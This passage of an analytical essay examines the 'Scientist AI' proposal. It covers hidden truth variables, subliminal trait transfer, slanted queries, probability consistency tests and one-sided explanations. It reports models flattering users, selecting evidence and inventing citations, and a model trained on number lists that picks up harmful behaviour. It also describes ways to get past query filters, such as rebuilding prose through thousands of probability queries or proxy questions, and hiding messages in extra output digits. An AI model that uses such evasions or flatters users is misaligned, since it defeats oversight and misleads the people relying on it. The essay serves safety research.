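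The models in that experiment are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. It also applies to numbers that are never expressed in text. A probe has no wording to imitate, but the probabilities it produces can be consistent and still reflect somebody's opinion.

### Truth as a hidden cause of what people say

Scientist AI is meant to avoid this through its rule that the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" as a possible cause whenever someone has written $x$. These possible causes are hidden variables. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier work on ELK assumed the hidden variables were unnamed. A developer would have to search the network for the one that represented the diamond. In Scientist AI, each hidden variable has a name in ordinary language, so the developer can ask about it directly, but this helps only if the variable represents what its name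 describes.

A small calculation shows both the attraction of the idea and its main difficulty. Suppose ten people say that the restaurant has closed. One theory has no hidden cause, and each person says "closed" with probability 0.5. The chance that all ten do is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. In another theory, the restaurant has a 50% chance of having closed, and each person reports its state correctly 90% of the time. The chance of ten reports of closure is then

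$$0.5\times 0.9^{10} + 0.5\times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.174.$$

This theory explains the reports nearly 180 times better, so training would strongly favor a hidden cause. But the hidden cause could also be a rumor. If there is a 50% chance that a rumor of closure is going around, and people go along with the prevailing story 90% of the time, the calculation gives the same 0.174. Even a thousand reports would not be enough to distinguish the closure from the rumor.

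Evidence that doesn't come from people can help distinguish a real closure from a rumor. Suppose the data also include electricity readings, which would be low with probability 0.95 if the restaurant had closed but 0.5 if there were only a rumor. A low reading favors the closure by 1.9 to 1. If ten different restaurants are reported closed and all have low readings, the combined readings favor the hypothesis that people are reporting real closures by more than 600 to 1.

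A good model of the world would contain both closures and rumors of closures, since both happen. It would then have to link the sentence "The restaurant has closed" to the closure rather than the rumor, even when one occurs without the other.

In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely here on two unproven assumptions. The first is that with enough data, hidden facts will play a central part in the theories that best explain the records. They argue that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world. Facts also constrain each other. If the restaurant closed in May, it didn't serve dinner in June, but two people's statements can contradict each other and still both be recorded accurately.

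The second assumption is that the Predictor will understand statements in factual syntax as people intend them. The same words appear in people's claims and in the name of the hidden fact. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to keep the meaning fixed. If the variable meant something else, such as "people believe the restaurant has closed", the theory would have to be more complex to keep that meaning consistent with everything else, and training favors simple theories.

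This argument is fairly convincing for restaurants, where electricity meters and tax records exist. It is weaker where everyone's beliefs are wrong in the same way and nothing in the data measures the fact independently. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for most topics we would like to ask about, including what people want, psychology, history and society, there are usually only communication acts. In these areas the Predictor would have to apply a distinction it learned from measurements and theorems, and nobody has shown that it would.

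LawZero answers the theorem about indifferent training by requiring a training penalty that reaches zero only at the posterior. A Predictor that copied human opinion where it differed from the posterior would then receive a higher penalty. But no one has yet built an objective that meets this requirement, and even a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly can give the wrong kind of answer if the starting beliefs and the data leave open whether a variable means "closed" or "said to be closed".

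In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that the design does not solve the problem, since the system might know something and fail to reveal it. He hopes that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system when it is highly confident that a statement is true or false, though they should be cautious when its answer is that it doesn't know.

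Most useful questions have uncertain answers, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. Even when it is uncertain whether a restaurant will close, the statement "the posterior probability that it will close is between 0.5 and 0.6" is either true or false, given the data and the starting beliefs, and the system could in principle work out which with enough computation. This extends the protection to uncertain events, but it still depends on the variable having the intended meaning, because a confident statement about the probability of the wrong variable is misleading.

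When an audience member asked what might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out the meanings of hidden variables drifting during training. He suggested comparing them with the meanings an ordinary language model would give. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the Predictor assigns words the meanings people do, but it is less useful for detecting a variable that follows popular opinion, since the ordinary model may make the same mistake.

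The July paper suggests more direct tests. Experimenters could ask about the same claim in factual syntax and as a communication act, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also try the factual syntax on subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but people's claims. The most informative tests would use false popular beliefs and keep the measurements that refute them out of the training data. If the Predictor simply agreed with the majority in these tests, that would count against the design, though some such errors are unavoidable when the remaining evidence is misleading.

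The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can deduce the correct causes from correlations in passive data without making causal assumptions or taking actions, and that training on human data again produces a model that can play a malicious character. One reader replied in the comments that some helpful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. Someone answered that such a system would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

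The objection about causes is too strong, because records of other people's experiments also contain information about what happens when someone intervenes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the training data could include what various agents did and what followed. But the exchange in the comments does raise a real problem, which is that the more the system relies on people usually being right, the harder it is to separate what is true from what people believe.

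### Traits that pass through numbers

A model's habits can pass to another model through numbers with no apparent meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

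The effect extended beyond harmless preferences to harmful behavior. Cloud and colleagues trained a model to behave badly, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A copy trained on what remained still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions.

The transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting points. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result that if two models start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. This suggests that the lists contain small statistical traces that affect a network with nearly the same parameters, rather than a code that any reader could learn.

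The finding therefore matters very little for a person reading a probability, because reading a number like 0.45 won't give them a preference for owls. The Predictor is also much more constrained than a model that can continue a list with any numbers, since each question has one correct answer. Its small errors could still carry traces of this kind, especially if it reports many decimal places.

The finding matters more for how developers train the Predictor. LawZero's full design starts from random parameters, which should prevent this kind of transfer from existing chatbots. The cheaper experiment starts with an existing language model, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees would not apply to it. If the developers also used a model from the same family to rewrite the training data, that could create the conditions for transfer. A later Predictor that learned from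 an earlier one's probabilities would face the same risk if both began with the same parameters. Using an unrelated model to prepare the data, or starting from new random parameters, should remove most of the risk.

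## Which propositions may be asked, and who words them

People rarely ask questions in the form the Predictor accepts. A shopkeeper might ask "Why is the council's reckless new bike lane killing the shops on Elm Street?", and someone has to turn that into statements that are true or false. Whoever words those statements decides what the probabilities will be about, so the asker's view can affect the answer even if the Predictor makes no mistake.

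### Sentences that need a speaker

"Hello!" is not a valid proposition because it asserts nothing. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as the expression of a preference, although it looks like an assertion. Adding a speaker turns both into valid propositions, because "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are each either true or false.

The color sentence can also become "Yoshua said that red is the best color", which reports only what he said. People sometimes praise red to please a friend who has just painted the kitchen that color. The report of what they said is then true, but the claim that they prefer red may be false. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. Preferences are similar, so the Predictor can at best infer how probable a given preference is.

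Moral claims are also attributed to a speaker, so "Torture is wrong" enters the training data as a record that a certain person said it. Everyone can agree on whether the person said it, including philosophers who think moral sentences are neither true nor false. Recording the claim this way avoids taking a side on whether moral sentences can be true or false, but it doesn't answer the moral question. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value, and say that the system is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth.

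Suppose a user wants to know whether it would be wrong to move their father into a care home against his wishes. The Predictor could estimate the chance that he would have fewer falls there, or that most people in a survey would disapprove. LawZero says the Predictor could also predict whether an action violates a particular moral principle, but the user would have to supply the principle. None of these probabilities establishes whether the move is wrong. The survey estimate is the easiest to mistake for a moral verdict, but it only forecasts what people would say.

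Vague sentences are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to have "semantic coverage", meaning it should not confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data warrant it. Suppose a user asks about "The restaurant will be a success by March 2030". If success means still trading, the probability is 0.45, and if it means having made a profit, the probability is 0.25. A Predictor that finds the two readings equally likely should answer 0.35. That answer is reasonable for the vague sentence but wrong for both precise ones, and the user can't see how much of the uncertainty comes from the meaning of "success".

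### How the asker's view gets into the query

The shopkeeper's question assumes that the bike lane is hurting the shops. A "why" question has no probability, so someone has to propose a cause, such as "Lost parking is the main reason the lane reduced sales". If someone puts "The lane reduced sales" into the context, the Predictor has to treat it as true.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the lane reduced sales at all, and a 0.8 chance that parking is the main reason if it did. (All the figures for Elm Street are invented.) The query correctly returns 0.8 because it assumes that the lane reduced sales, but the shopkeeper will probably take that number as confirmation that it did. The chance that the lane reduced sales mainly through lost parking is only $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The simplest remedy is to ask for the probability of the assumption first and show it next to the 0.8. Another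 is to record the assumption as something the shopkeeper said, as with the restaurant owner's "excellent" location.

A proposition can also contain an assumption. "The damage to the shops will end by 2028" and "The damage to the shops will continue after 2028" both assume that there was damage, so both are false if there was none, even though they look like opposites. If the chance of damage is 0.3 and the two outcomes are equally likely, each sentence has a probability of 0.15. These add up to 0.3, and the missing 0.7 is the chance that there was no damage. Asking for both probabilities therefore reveals the assumption. Pairing the first sentence with "It is false that the damage will end by 2028" would not reveal it, because this denial is also true if there was no damage. Its probability is therefore 0.85, and the pair adds up to 1.

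Whoever words the proposition must also decide what to do with loaded words. "Reckless" expresses a judgment and can be dropped, or replaced by a claim about accidents. "Killing" has to become a measurable change, and the choice of threshold can matter more than anything the Predictor does. The chance that sales in 2027 will be lower than in 2025 might be 0.55, the chance that they will be at least 5% lower 0.25, and the chance that they will be at least 20% lower 0.04. An opponent of the lane would quote the 0.55 and a supporter the 0.04. Both figures are correct, but neither measures whether the lane is responsible for a fall in sales.

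Choosing which propositions to ask can slant the result further. A shopkeeper might ask about lost parking, late deliveries and angry customers, but not about injured cyclists or shoppers who arrive by bike. The list could then turn readers against the bike lane even if every probability on it were accurate.

A chat model that translates the questions may have learned to take the asker's side, which would slant the propositions before they reach the Predictor. In Fornasiere and colleagues' overview, the generator's job is to propose insightful questions and spot meaningless ones. They do not hold it to the estimator's standard of neutrality, because the estimator evaluates its output. This is a good defense against false statements, but the estimator can't evaluate a proposition that nobody proposed. A fixed rule could help, such as always asking about the benefits too when a user asks about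 the harms.

### False assumptions in current models

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how chat models handle assumptions like the shopkeeper's. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and worded a query about each one at five strengths. The mildest was a neutral question, the second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third referred to supposed evidence for it. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with citations.

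Models that reason before answering were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall than the same models with little or no reasoning. They still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five wordings, and 37% to 70% at the strongest wording. The models tested in December 2025 included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

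Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two open models had supported false claims. In 43% of these cases, the reasoning showed the model selecting favorable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

A system that returns only probabilities can't write the article, so the figures for the strongest wordings overstate the risk for such a system. The milder wordings are more relevant, because a phrase like "given the evidence that the lane reduced sales" can go into the context almost unchanged, and a Predictor that takes the context as given can't reject it.

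The grammar of a question can also be leading. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the more neutral "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" because wording like "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. A Predictor that takes statements instead of questions avoids this problem, but it can still give a statement and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1.

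### Checks that prose does not allow

Probabilities have to obey exact rules, such as that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and a tester can check these rules without knowing which propositions are true. Free-text answers can also contradict each other, but a tester can't check them with arithmetic.

| Check | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The lane will be open in 2030" and "The lane will not be open in 2030" | The probabilities add up to 1 |
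| Paraphrase | "The lane will have closed by 2030" and "The lane will have shut by 2030" | The probabilities are equal |
| Entailment | "Sales will fall by at least 20%" and "Sales will fall by at least 5%" | The first probability is no higher than the second |

Bengio and colleagues propose testing a trained Predictor with minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. A pair can match a factual statement with a report of someone saying it, or a statement with its paraphrase, translation, contradiction or entailment. Translations are particularly useful for detecting imitation. If "The lane reduced sales" gets a higher probability in English than in French, the Predictor may be following what English speakers tend to write about bike lanes.

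The size of a violation can be scored in more than one way. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculate how much a trader could earn for certain by correcting the forecasts. Write $a$ for the forecast of a proposition and $b$ for the forecast of its negation, so that $1-b$ is a second, implied forecast of the proposition. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the guaranteed profit is

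$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

If the forecasts for a proposition and its negation are both 0.4, they fall 0.2 short of 1 and the profit is 0.041. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.79 fall short by the same amount, but the profit is 0.145. This makes sense because a forecast of 0.79 for the negation implies 0.21 for the proposition, and 0.01 and 0.21 are very different claims about a rare event. In the first case, the forecast is 0.4 and the implied probability is 0.6, which are both close to even odds. The formula also shows that the negation check is a paraphrase check that compares the forecast for the proposition with 1 minus the forecast for its negation.

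Language models have often failed such checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and work by Paleka and colleagues for failures of negation and entailment checks. Newer results vary widely by model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, and worked out the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at the stated odds. One model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167.

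Guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the forecasts ten times as inconsistent, and adding a news headline about the company also made them worse. A user's story about their shop would enter the Predictor's context in the same way.

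Models answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested negation, paraphrase and entailment with questions about future events. When each question had its own conversation, the three models tested gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the scenarios on almost every check. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These rates don't measure how large the inconsistencies were. The best models in Potash's test had only small gaps even across separate calls, but his problems were self-contained.

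Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to keep no memory of previous queries, so it can't copy its earlier answers. It has to pass the harder version of the test, and all of its consistency would have to come from training. LawZero plans to use inconsistencies as a training signal, so a finished Predictor might pass tests of the rules it was trained on. Testers would learn more by checking relations that they had kept out of training.

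### A model that returns only probabilities

One commercial system already has roughly the output format that LawZero proposes. Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev is not a Scientist AI, since nobody has said that it learned from contextualized data, but it shows how well a model that outputs only probabilities can follow the rules.

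Li and colleagues gave Jev 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For every label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. For the open chat model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode turned off, the average error was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its next-word probabilities. With the next-word method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

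So Jev is more consistent than this chat model, but the wording of a question still affects its answers. When Li and colleagues asked about each of the three labels by name in separate questions, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14, an average of 0.38 per label instead of the correct 0.33. The errors were largest where Jev was least certain. This is a problem for questions like the shopkeeper's, where there is little evidence and the person asking chooses which possibility to name.

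*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) reports a stronger version of the same bias in small open models. In its simulation, model-driven agents saw each other's probabilities and updated their own. When Qwen3-4B judged a claim and its opposite from equivalent positions, its two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. In a separate test with three small models, replacing a claim with its opposite caused errors two to ten times as large as the changes caused by rewording it.

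A simple repair is to ask about both the claim and its negation, then average the two implied probabilities of the claim. If a model gives 0.70 to the claim and 0.48 to its negation, the implied probabilities are 0.70 and 0.52, which average 0.61. This cancels a general tendency to agree with whatever statement the model is given. In Imel and Qi's simulations, it also reduced the squared error averaged over the two wordings, but by the last round it beat the better wording in only one of the three models.

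Averaging does not remove consistent flattery. Suppose the correct probability that the lane reduced sales is 0.3, but a system answers 0.5 because that answer will please the shopkeeper. If it also gives 0.5 to the negation, the two answers sum to 1 and pass the check. To expose the problem, someone would have to ask again on behalf of a cyclist who likes the lane.

A model that passes the negation check can still break the other rules. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1, but the model made some errors with combined events, such as rating "A and B" as more likely than one of the two alone. Li and colleagues point out that consistent probabilities can also be worthless, since a system that gives every label 1/3 and every negation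 2/3, regardless of the text, satisfies all their rules.

### Rebuilding a paragraph from probabilities

Someone can still get flattering prose from a Predictor that returns only probabilities by asking it enough questions about how a half-finished text continues. Bengio and colleagues argue that such questions recover ordinary next-word prediction, and their argument applies to any Predictor that approximates its training target well. They make the argument to show that contextualization loses no predictive ability, and they haven't tested it on a trained system.

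Asking about every word separately would be slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 300-word reply would take 15 million queries. A program can do much better by giving each word a code of 16 binary digits, which is enough because $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. It then asks for one digit at a time:

$$P(\text{word}) = \prod_{i=1}^{16} P(d_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$th digit of the word's code, and every probability also depends on the text so far.

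For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and a friendly adviser replying to the restaurant owner has written "Your plan is". The next word is "great" with probability 0.5, "good" with 0.2, "risky" with 0.2 and "poor" with 0.1, and their codes are 00, 01, 10 and 11 respectively. The program queries the Predictor for the probability that the code starts with 0 and gets 0.7. It then uses a random number to pick 0 with that probability. If it picks 0, it queries the probability that the second digit is also 0 and gets $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$. It therefore writes "great" with probability $0.7 \times 0.71 = 0.5$, exactly as often as the adviser would.

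With the full vocabulary, each word takes 16 queries, so 300 words take 4,800. That is a lot to ask by hand, but a program can do it easily. Li and colleagues paid 7.6 cents for 3,360 calls to Jev, and at that price 4,800 calls would cost about 11 cents. The resulting text would contain all the adviser's praise and selective anecdotes, even though each of the Predictor's answers was a single honest probability.

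So many queries are needed because a percentage carries far less information than a free-text answer. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so 300 words carry at most about 4,700 bits, or 700 times as much as one percentage. Real prose carries less because readers can partly guess what comes next. If each word were as hard to guess as a choice among 64 equally likely words, 300 words would carry 1,800 bits, still about 270 times as much as one percentage.

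Rounding the Predictor's answers is part of the protection, because extra digits could carry a hidden message. In Bengio and colleagues' definition, the Predictor reports its answers to a fixed number of binary digits, and 32 digits would be enough to encode two words from the vocabulary. Such a message would need a reader who knew the code, and nothing in the proposed training would reward the Predictor for sending one. But users don't need that much precision, and rounding to whole percentages would remove most of the room for a message.

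The number of bits does not measure how much harm an answer can do. A false 95% for "Your business partner is stealing from you" fits in under 7 bits and could end a friendship.

### Banning questions about what people would do

The 4,800 queries are all about what somebody would write next, so forbidding such questions is the obvious way to stop them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two rules for a public version of Scientist AI and are optimistic that these may be enough. Users could ask only in factual syntax, or "fact mode", and could not ask about the behavior of agents. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden queries and those likely to cause serious harm.

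Fact mode also needs a rule against questions about agents. In their example, a user asks what, factually, an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. The word "factually" doesn't exclude this question, because there is a fact about what the chemist would do. There is also a fact about what a flattering adviser would write, so without the rule a user could reconstruct the adviser's reply by asking factual questions.

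The ban would rule out many useful questions. A strict reading would still allow questions about rain in Montreal, but it would exclude elections, ceasefires, and whether a tenant will pay the rent. It would probably also exclude the restaurant forecast, since the restaurant's survival depends on what customers, the bank and the owner do. Fornasiere and colleagues' own list of useful questions includes whether a policy would decrease carbon emissions, which depends on how companies and drivers react to it.

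A looser rule could allow questions about overall outcomes and forbid only those about what a particular person would say or do. This would permit the emissions question and most forecasts, but it would be easier to evade. Instead of asking what an adviser would write, a user could ask whether a certain file will contain the word "great" tomorrow. To block this, the filter would have to detect that the file's contents depend on what an adviser writes.

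The ban would also rule out some repairs of invalid sentences. "This is wrong" can be repaired by adding a speaker, as in "Most doctors would call this wrong", but the result is a prediction about what people would say. Under the strict rule, a user with a moral question could ask about an action's physical consequences or whether it violates a stated principle, but not about other people's judgments.

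A ban on questions about people's behavior can apply only to the questions users ask. The system itself has to predict what a user will do with an answer to estimate whether releasing it would cause harm, so the Predictor must still model people's behavior.

A limit on the number of queries might block reconstruction with fewer drawbacks. With 100 queries a day, a user could rebuild about six words a day, so the 300-word reply would take 48 days. Most people with ordinary questions would never notice the limit. However, a group of users could share the work. The program around the Predictor would also have to count the queries, since the Predictor has no memory.

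Both rules from Fornasiere and colleagues restrict what people can ask but don't improve the answers to the questions they allow. "This herbal tea shortens colds" passes because it is a factual proposition that mentions no agent. If the Predictor has picked up the enthusiasm of people who sell herbal tea, it will give the user an inflated probability in fact mode too. The ability to imitate a flattering adviser also remains in the Predictor's parameters, and a developer or anyone who steals a copy can use it without going through the filter.

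## Explanations made of statements that each carry a probability

A patient who learns that a new migraine drug has a 0.54 chance of working will probably want to know why. The Explainer is the part of Scientist AI that gives reasons, and because it gives them in sentences, it brings back some of the opportunity for flattery and persuasion that a bare number removes. The Predictor attaches a probability to each sentence, which should expose false ones but does much less to prevent a misleading selection of true ones.

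### From proposed statements to an answer

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the system two ways to produce a probability. The Predictor can return a number directly from its neural network, or the system can work through an explanation:

1. The Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on the question. It can also link them, for example in a chain where each one depends on the one before.
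2. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely the original proposition is if the statements are true, and how likely it is if they are false.
4. The system averages the estimates from step 3, using the probabilities from step 2 as weights.

As a formula, this is

$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid z, x),$$

where $y$ is the proposition, $x$ is the context, and $z$ stands for each possible combination of true and false statements.

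Suppose the proposition is "The drug relieves migraines better than a placebo", and the context describes a trial in which patients reported less pain. The Explainer proposes the statement "The trial was properly blinded", meaning that neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking the drug. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.6. If it is true, the drug works with probability 0.7. If it is false, the probability is only 0.3, because patients who know they are taking a new drug often report feeling better anyway. (All the figures for the drug are invented.) The answer is then

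$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

One statement gives only two cases to average, but 20 statements give more than a million, and the Explainer could propose countless others, so the system has to sample. It picks "true" or "false" for each statement at random, according to the Predictor's probabilities, and records how likely the drug is to work in that case. It repeats this and averages the results. In the blinding example, 60% of the samples would give 0.7 and the rest 0.3. The average of ten samples would typically be off by about 6 percentage points, and the average of 100 by about 2.

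Bengio and colleagues expect explanations to help most where a direct guess is unreliable. Their example is a mathematical conjecture. A network given only the conjecture may have little basis for judging whether it is true, but a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence. The system can also show the user the sketch along with the probability.

In current models, working out an answer through an intermediate statement can make the estimate worse, even when each step looks reasonable. Potash compared such answers with direct ones in his consistency test, though he chose the intermediate statements himself, so there was no Explainer. In cases where a model's two answers differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds (about 12 percentage points near 50%), Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the averaged answers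 had larger errors than the direct ones. DeepSeek's mistakes came mainly from step 2, where it misjudged how likely the intermediate statement was. The comparison is rough because each of these models had only 16 to 32 such cases.

### What the training penalty can catch

If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, its direct answer equals the average. Suppose the Predictor keeps its three estimates about blinding but directly gives the drug a 0.75 chance of working. An average of 0.7 and 0.3 can't exceed 0.7, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose would penalize the mismatch.

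They argue that this makes it hard for the system to give an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion. For example, suppose an explanation includes the statement "The drug comes from a respected company", with a probability of 0.95. In an essay, this sentence would lend the drug some credibility. Here the Predictor also has to give the probability that the drug works if the statement is true, and the probability that it works if the statement is false. If the drug has a 0.54 chance of working whoever makes it, both will be 0.54, so a reader can see at once that the company's reputation doesn't support the conclusion.

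The penalty can also catch small errors that build up along a chain. Suppose the drug works only if five things are true, and each has a probability of 0.80 given the ones before it. The chance that it works is $0.80^5 = 0.33$. If the Predictor raises every step to 0.84, no single step looks suspicious, but the chance rises to $0.84^5 = 0.42$. Comparing 0.42 with a direct answer of 0.33 would reveal the error. The comparison would miss the error if the direct answer were too high by the same amount.

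Probabilities that are consistent with each other can still be wrong. The Predictor could assign a probability of 0.9 to the trial having been blinded, and give the drug a 0.56 chance of working if it was blinded and 0.36 if it wasn't. The weighted average would again be 0.54, so checking consistency would not show that 0.9 should have been 0.6. The full training objective is supposed to correct this error too, because it reaches its minimum only when every probability equals the posterior. But even perfect probabilities would not determine which statements an explanation should include.

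### Two explanations with the same answer

The Explainer could have proposed something other than blinding. The table adds two alternatives.

| Statement | Probability that it is true | Chance that the drug works if it is true | Chance that the drug works if it is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial was properly blinded" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| "A second laboratory has confirmed that the drug blocks pain signals" | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
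| "The company left an earlier, unsuccessful trial unpublished" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |

A patient who reads about the second laboratory will probably feel encouraged, and one who reads about the unpublished trial will probably feel wary, though neither has read anything false. The three rows are consistent with each other, so one Predictor could assign all these probabilities at once.

The averages match because the formula is a law of probability that holds for any statement $z$, so a perfect Predictor would arrive at 0.54 whichever statement the Explainer picked. Once the Predictor is accurate, a penalty on its probabilities gives the Explainer no reason to prefer a balanced explanation to a one-sided one. Earlier in training, the penalty may favor statements that improve the Predictor's estimates. These are likely to be informative, but they can all support the same answer.

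Wording can also introduce bias. "The trial was properly blinded (60%)" and "The trial was not properly blinded (40%)" contain the same information, but the second draws attention to what may have gone wrong. Order matters too, because many people will read the first reason more carefully than the fifth.

The Explainer can also make one piece of evidence look like several. It might state separately that a second laboratory confirmed the effect, saw it at two doses, and saw it in two kinds of tissue. All three statements are encouraging, but they come from the same experiment. The Predictor can account for the overlap, so its estimate might go from 0.54 to 0.58 after the first statement and hardly change after the other two. Showing the estimate after each statement would reveal how little the last two add, but listing the statements with only their own probabilities would not.

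This could happen even if the Explainer had no goals. If it learned to propose statements from the explanations people write, it could also learn their habit of putting good news first. Consequence invariance wouldn't remove a habit learned by imitation. Contextualization might not remove it either, because it works by keeping claims separate from facts, and a one-sided list of facts contains no false claims.

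### Why averaging doesn't balance what the user reads

Averaging over many explanations makes the number depend less on any one of them. But suppose the Explainer proposes the second laboratory 80% of the time and the unpublished trial 20% of the time, and each user sees one explanation. Every user gets the same 0.54, but four in five see only the encouraging reason. A user shown five randomly chosen explanations has a 67% chance of seeing the unpublished trial at least once ($1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$), though the encouraging explanation will usually still appear more often.

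If the Predictor is imperfect, the Explainer's preferences can also affect the number. Suppose the Predictor arrives at 0.60 when it reasons about the laboratory and 0.50 when it reasons about the unpublished trial. The average is $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.58$. Taking more samples brings the answer closer to 0.58, even though the correct value is 0.54.

In Potash's results, the average size of the gap between direct and averaged answers was 0.26 in log-odds for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When he reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several attempts should shrink them. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around nonzero values. He estimated the part that persisted across wordings at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. Asking Gemini the same thing many times would therefore leave much of its inconsistency.

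A better way to balance an explanation is to choose the displayed statements by a rule. The system could calculate how far, on average, learning whether a statement is true would move the answer:

$$M(z) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,\left|Q(y \mid z, x) - Q(y \mid x)\right|.$$

This is $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.24 = 0.192$ for blinding, 0.072 for the second laboratory, and 0.064 for the unpublished trial. The rule would therefore show the statement about blinding first, and blinding is what a patient or doctor should look into. The system could also show the strongest reason on each side.

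Displaying the full row also helps. If the statement about the second laboratory is false, the drug's chance falls to 0.18, the lowest figure in the table. Without that figure, the statement looks purely encouraging. But a row of conditional probabilities takes some effort to read, and none of these rules can show a consideration the Explainer never proposed.

### An untrusted generator and a trusted estimator

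Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce "misleading or self-serving arguments", because a neutral estimator evaluates its output. This separation lets the generator be creative while the developers concentrate their safety work on the estimator. The researchers compare this approach to a long tradition in computer science of pairing powerful but untrusted provers with limited but trustworthy verifiers.

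A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose an untrusted program outputs the statement that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives 83 and 97 as factors. Anyone can multiply them and confirm that the product is 8,051. It doesn't matter how the program found the factors or what its goal was. Omissions don't matter either, because no further fact could make 8,051 prime.

Evidence about a drug works differently, because a further fact can reverse the conclusion. A patient who knows only about the second laboratory may reasonably think the drug will probably work, then change their mind on learning about the unpublished trial. The estimator can confirm that each statement deserves its probability without confirming that the reader has seen enough statements. So the comparison with provers and verifiers supports LawZero's position on the number much better than its position on the explanation.

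Research on debate offers a closer parallel. In debate, AI systems argue about a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have checked alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that divides the work much as Scientist AI does. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator puts a probability on each.

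Their protocol responds to a weakness in earlier forms of debate. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime and splits this into smaller claims that there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. An honest opponent knows that one of these claims must be false, but has to identify it to win and can't tell which one it is.

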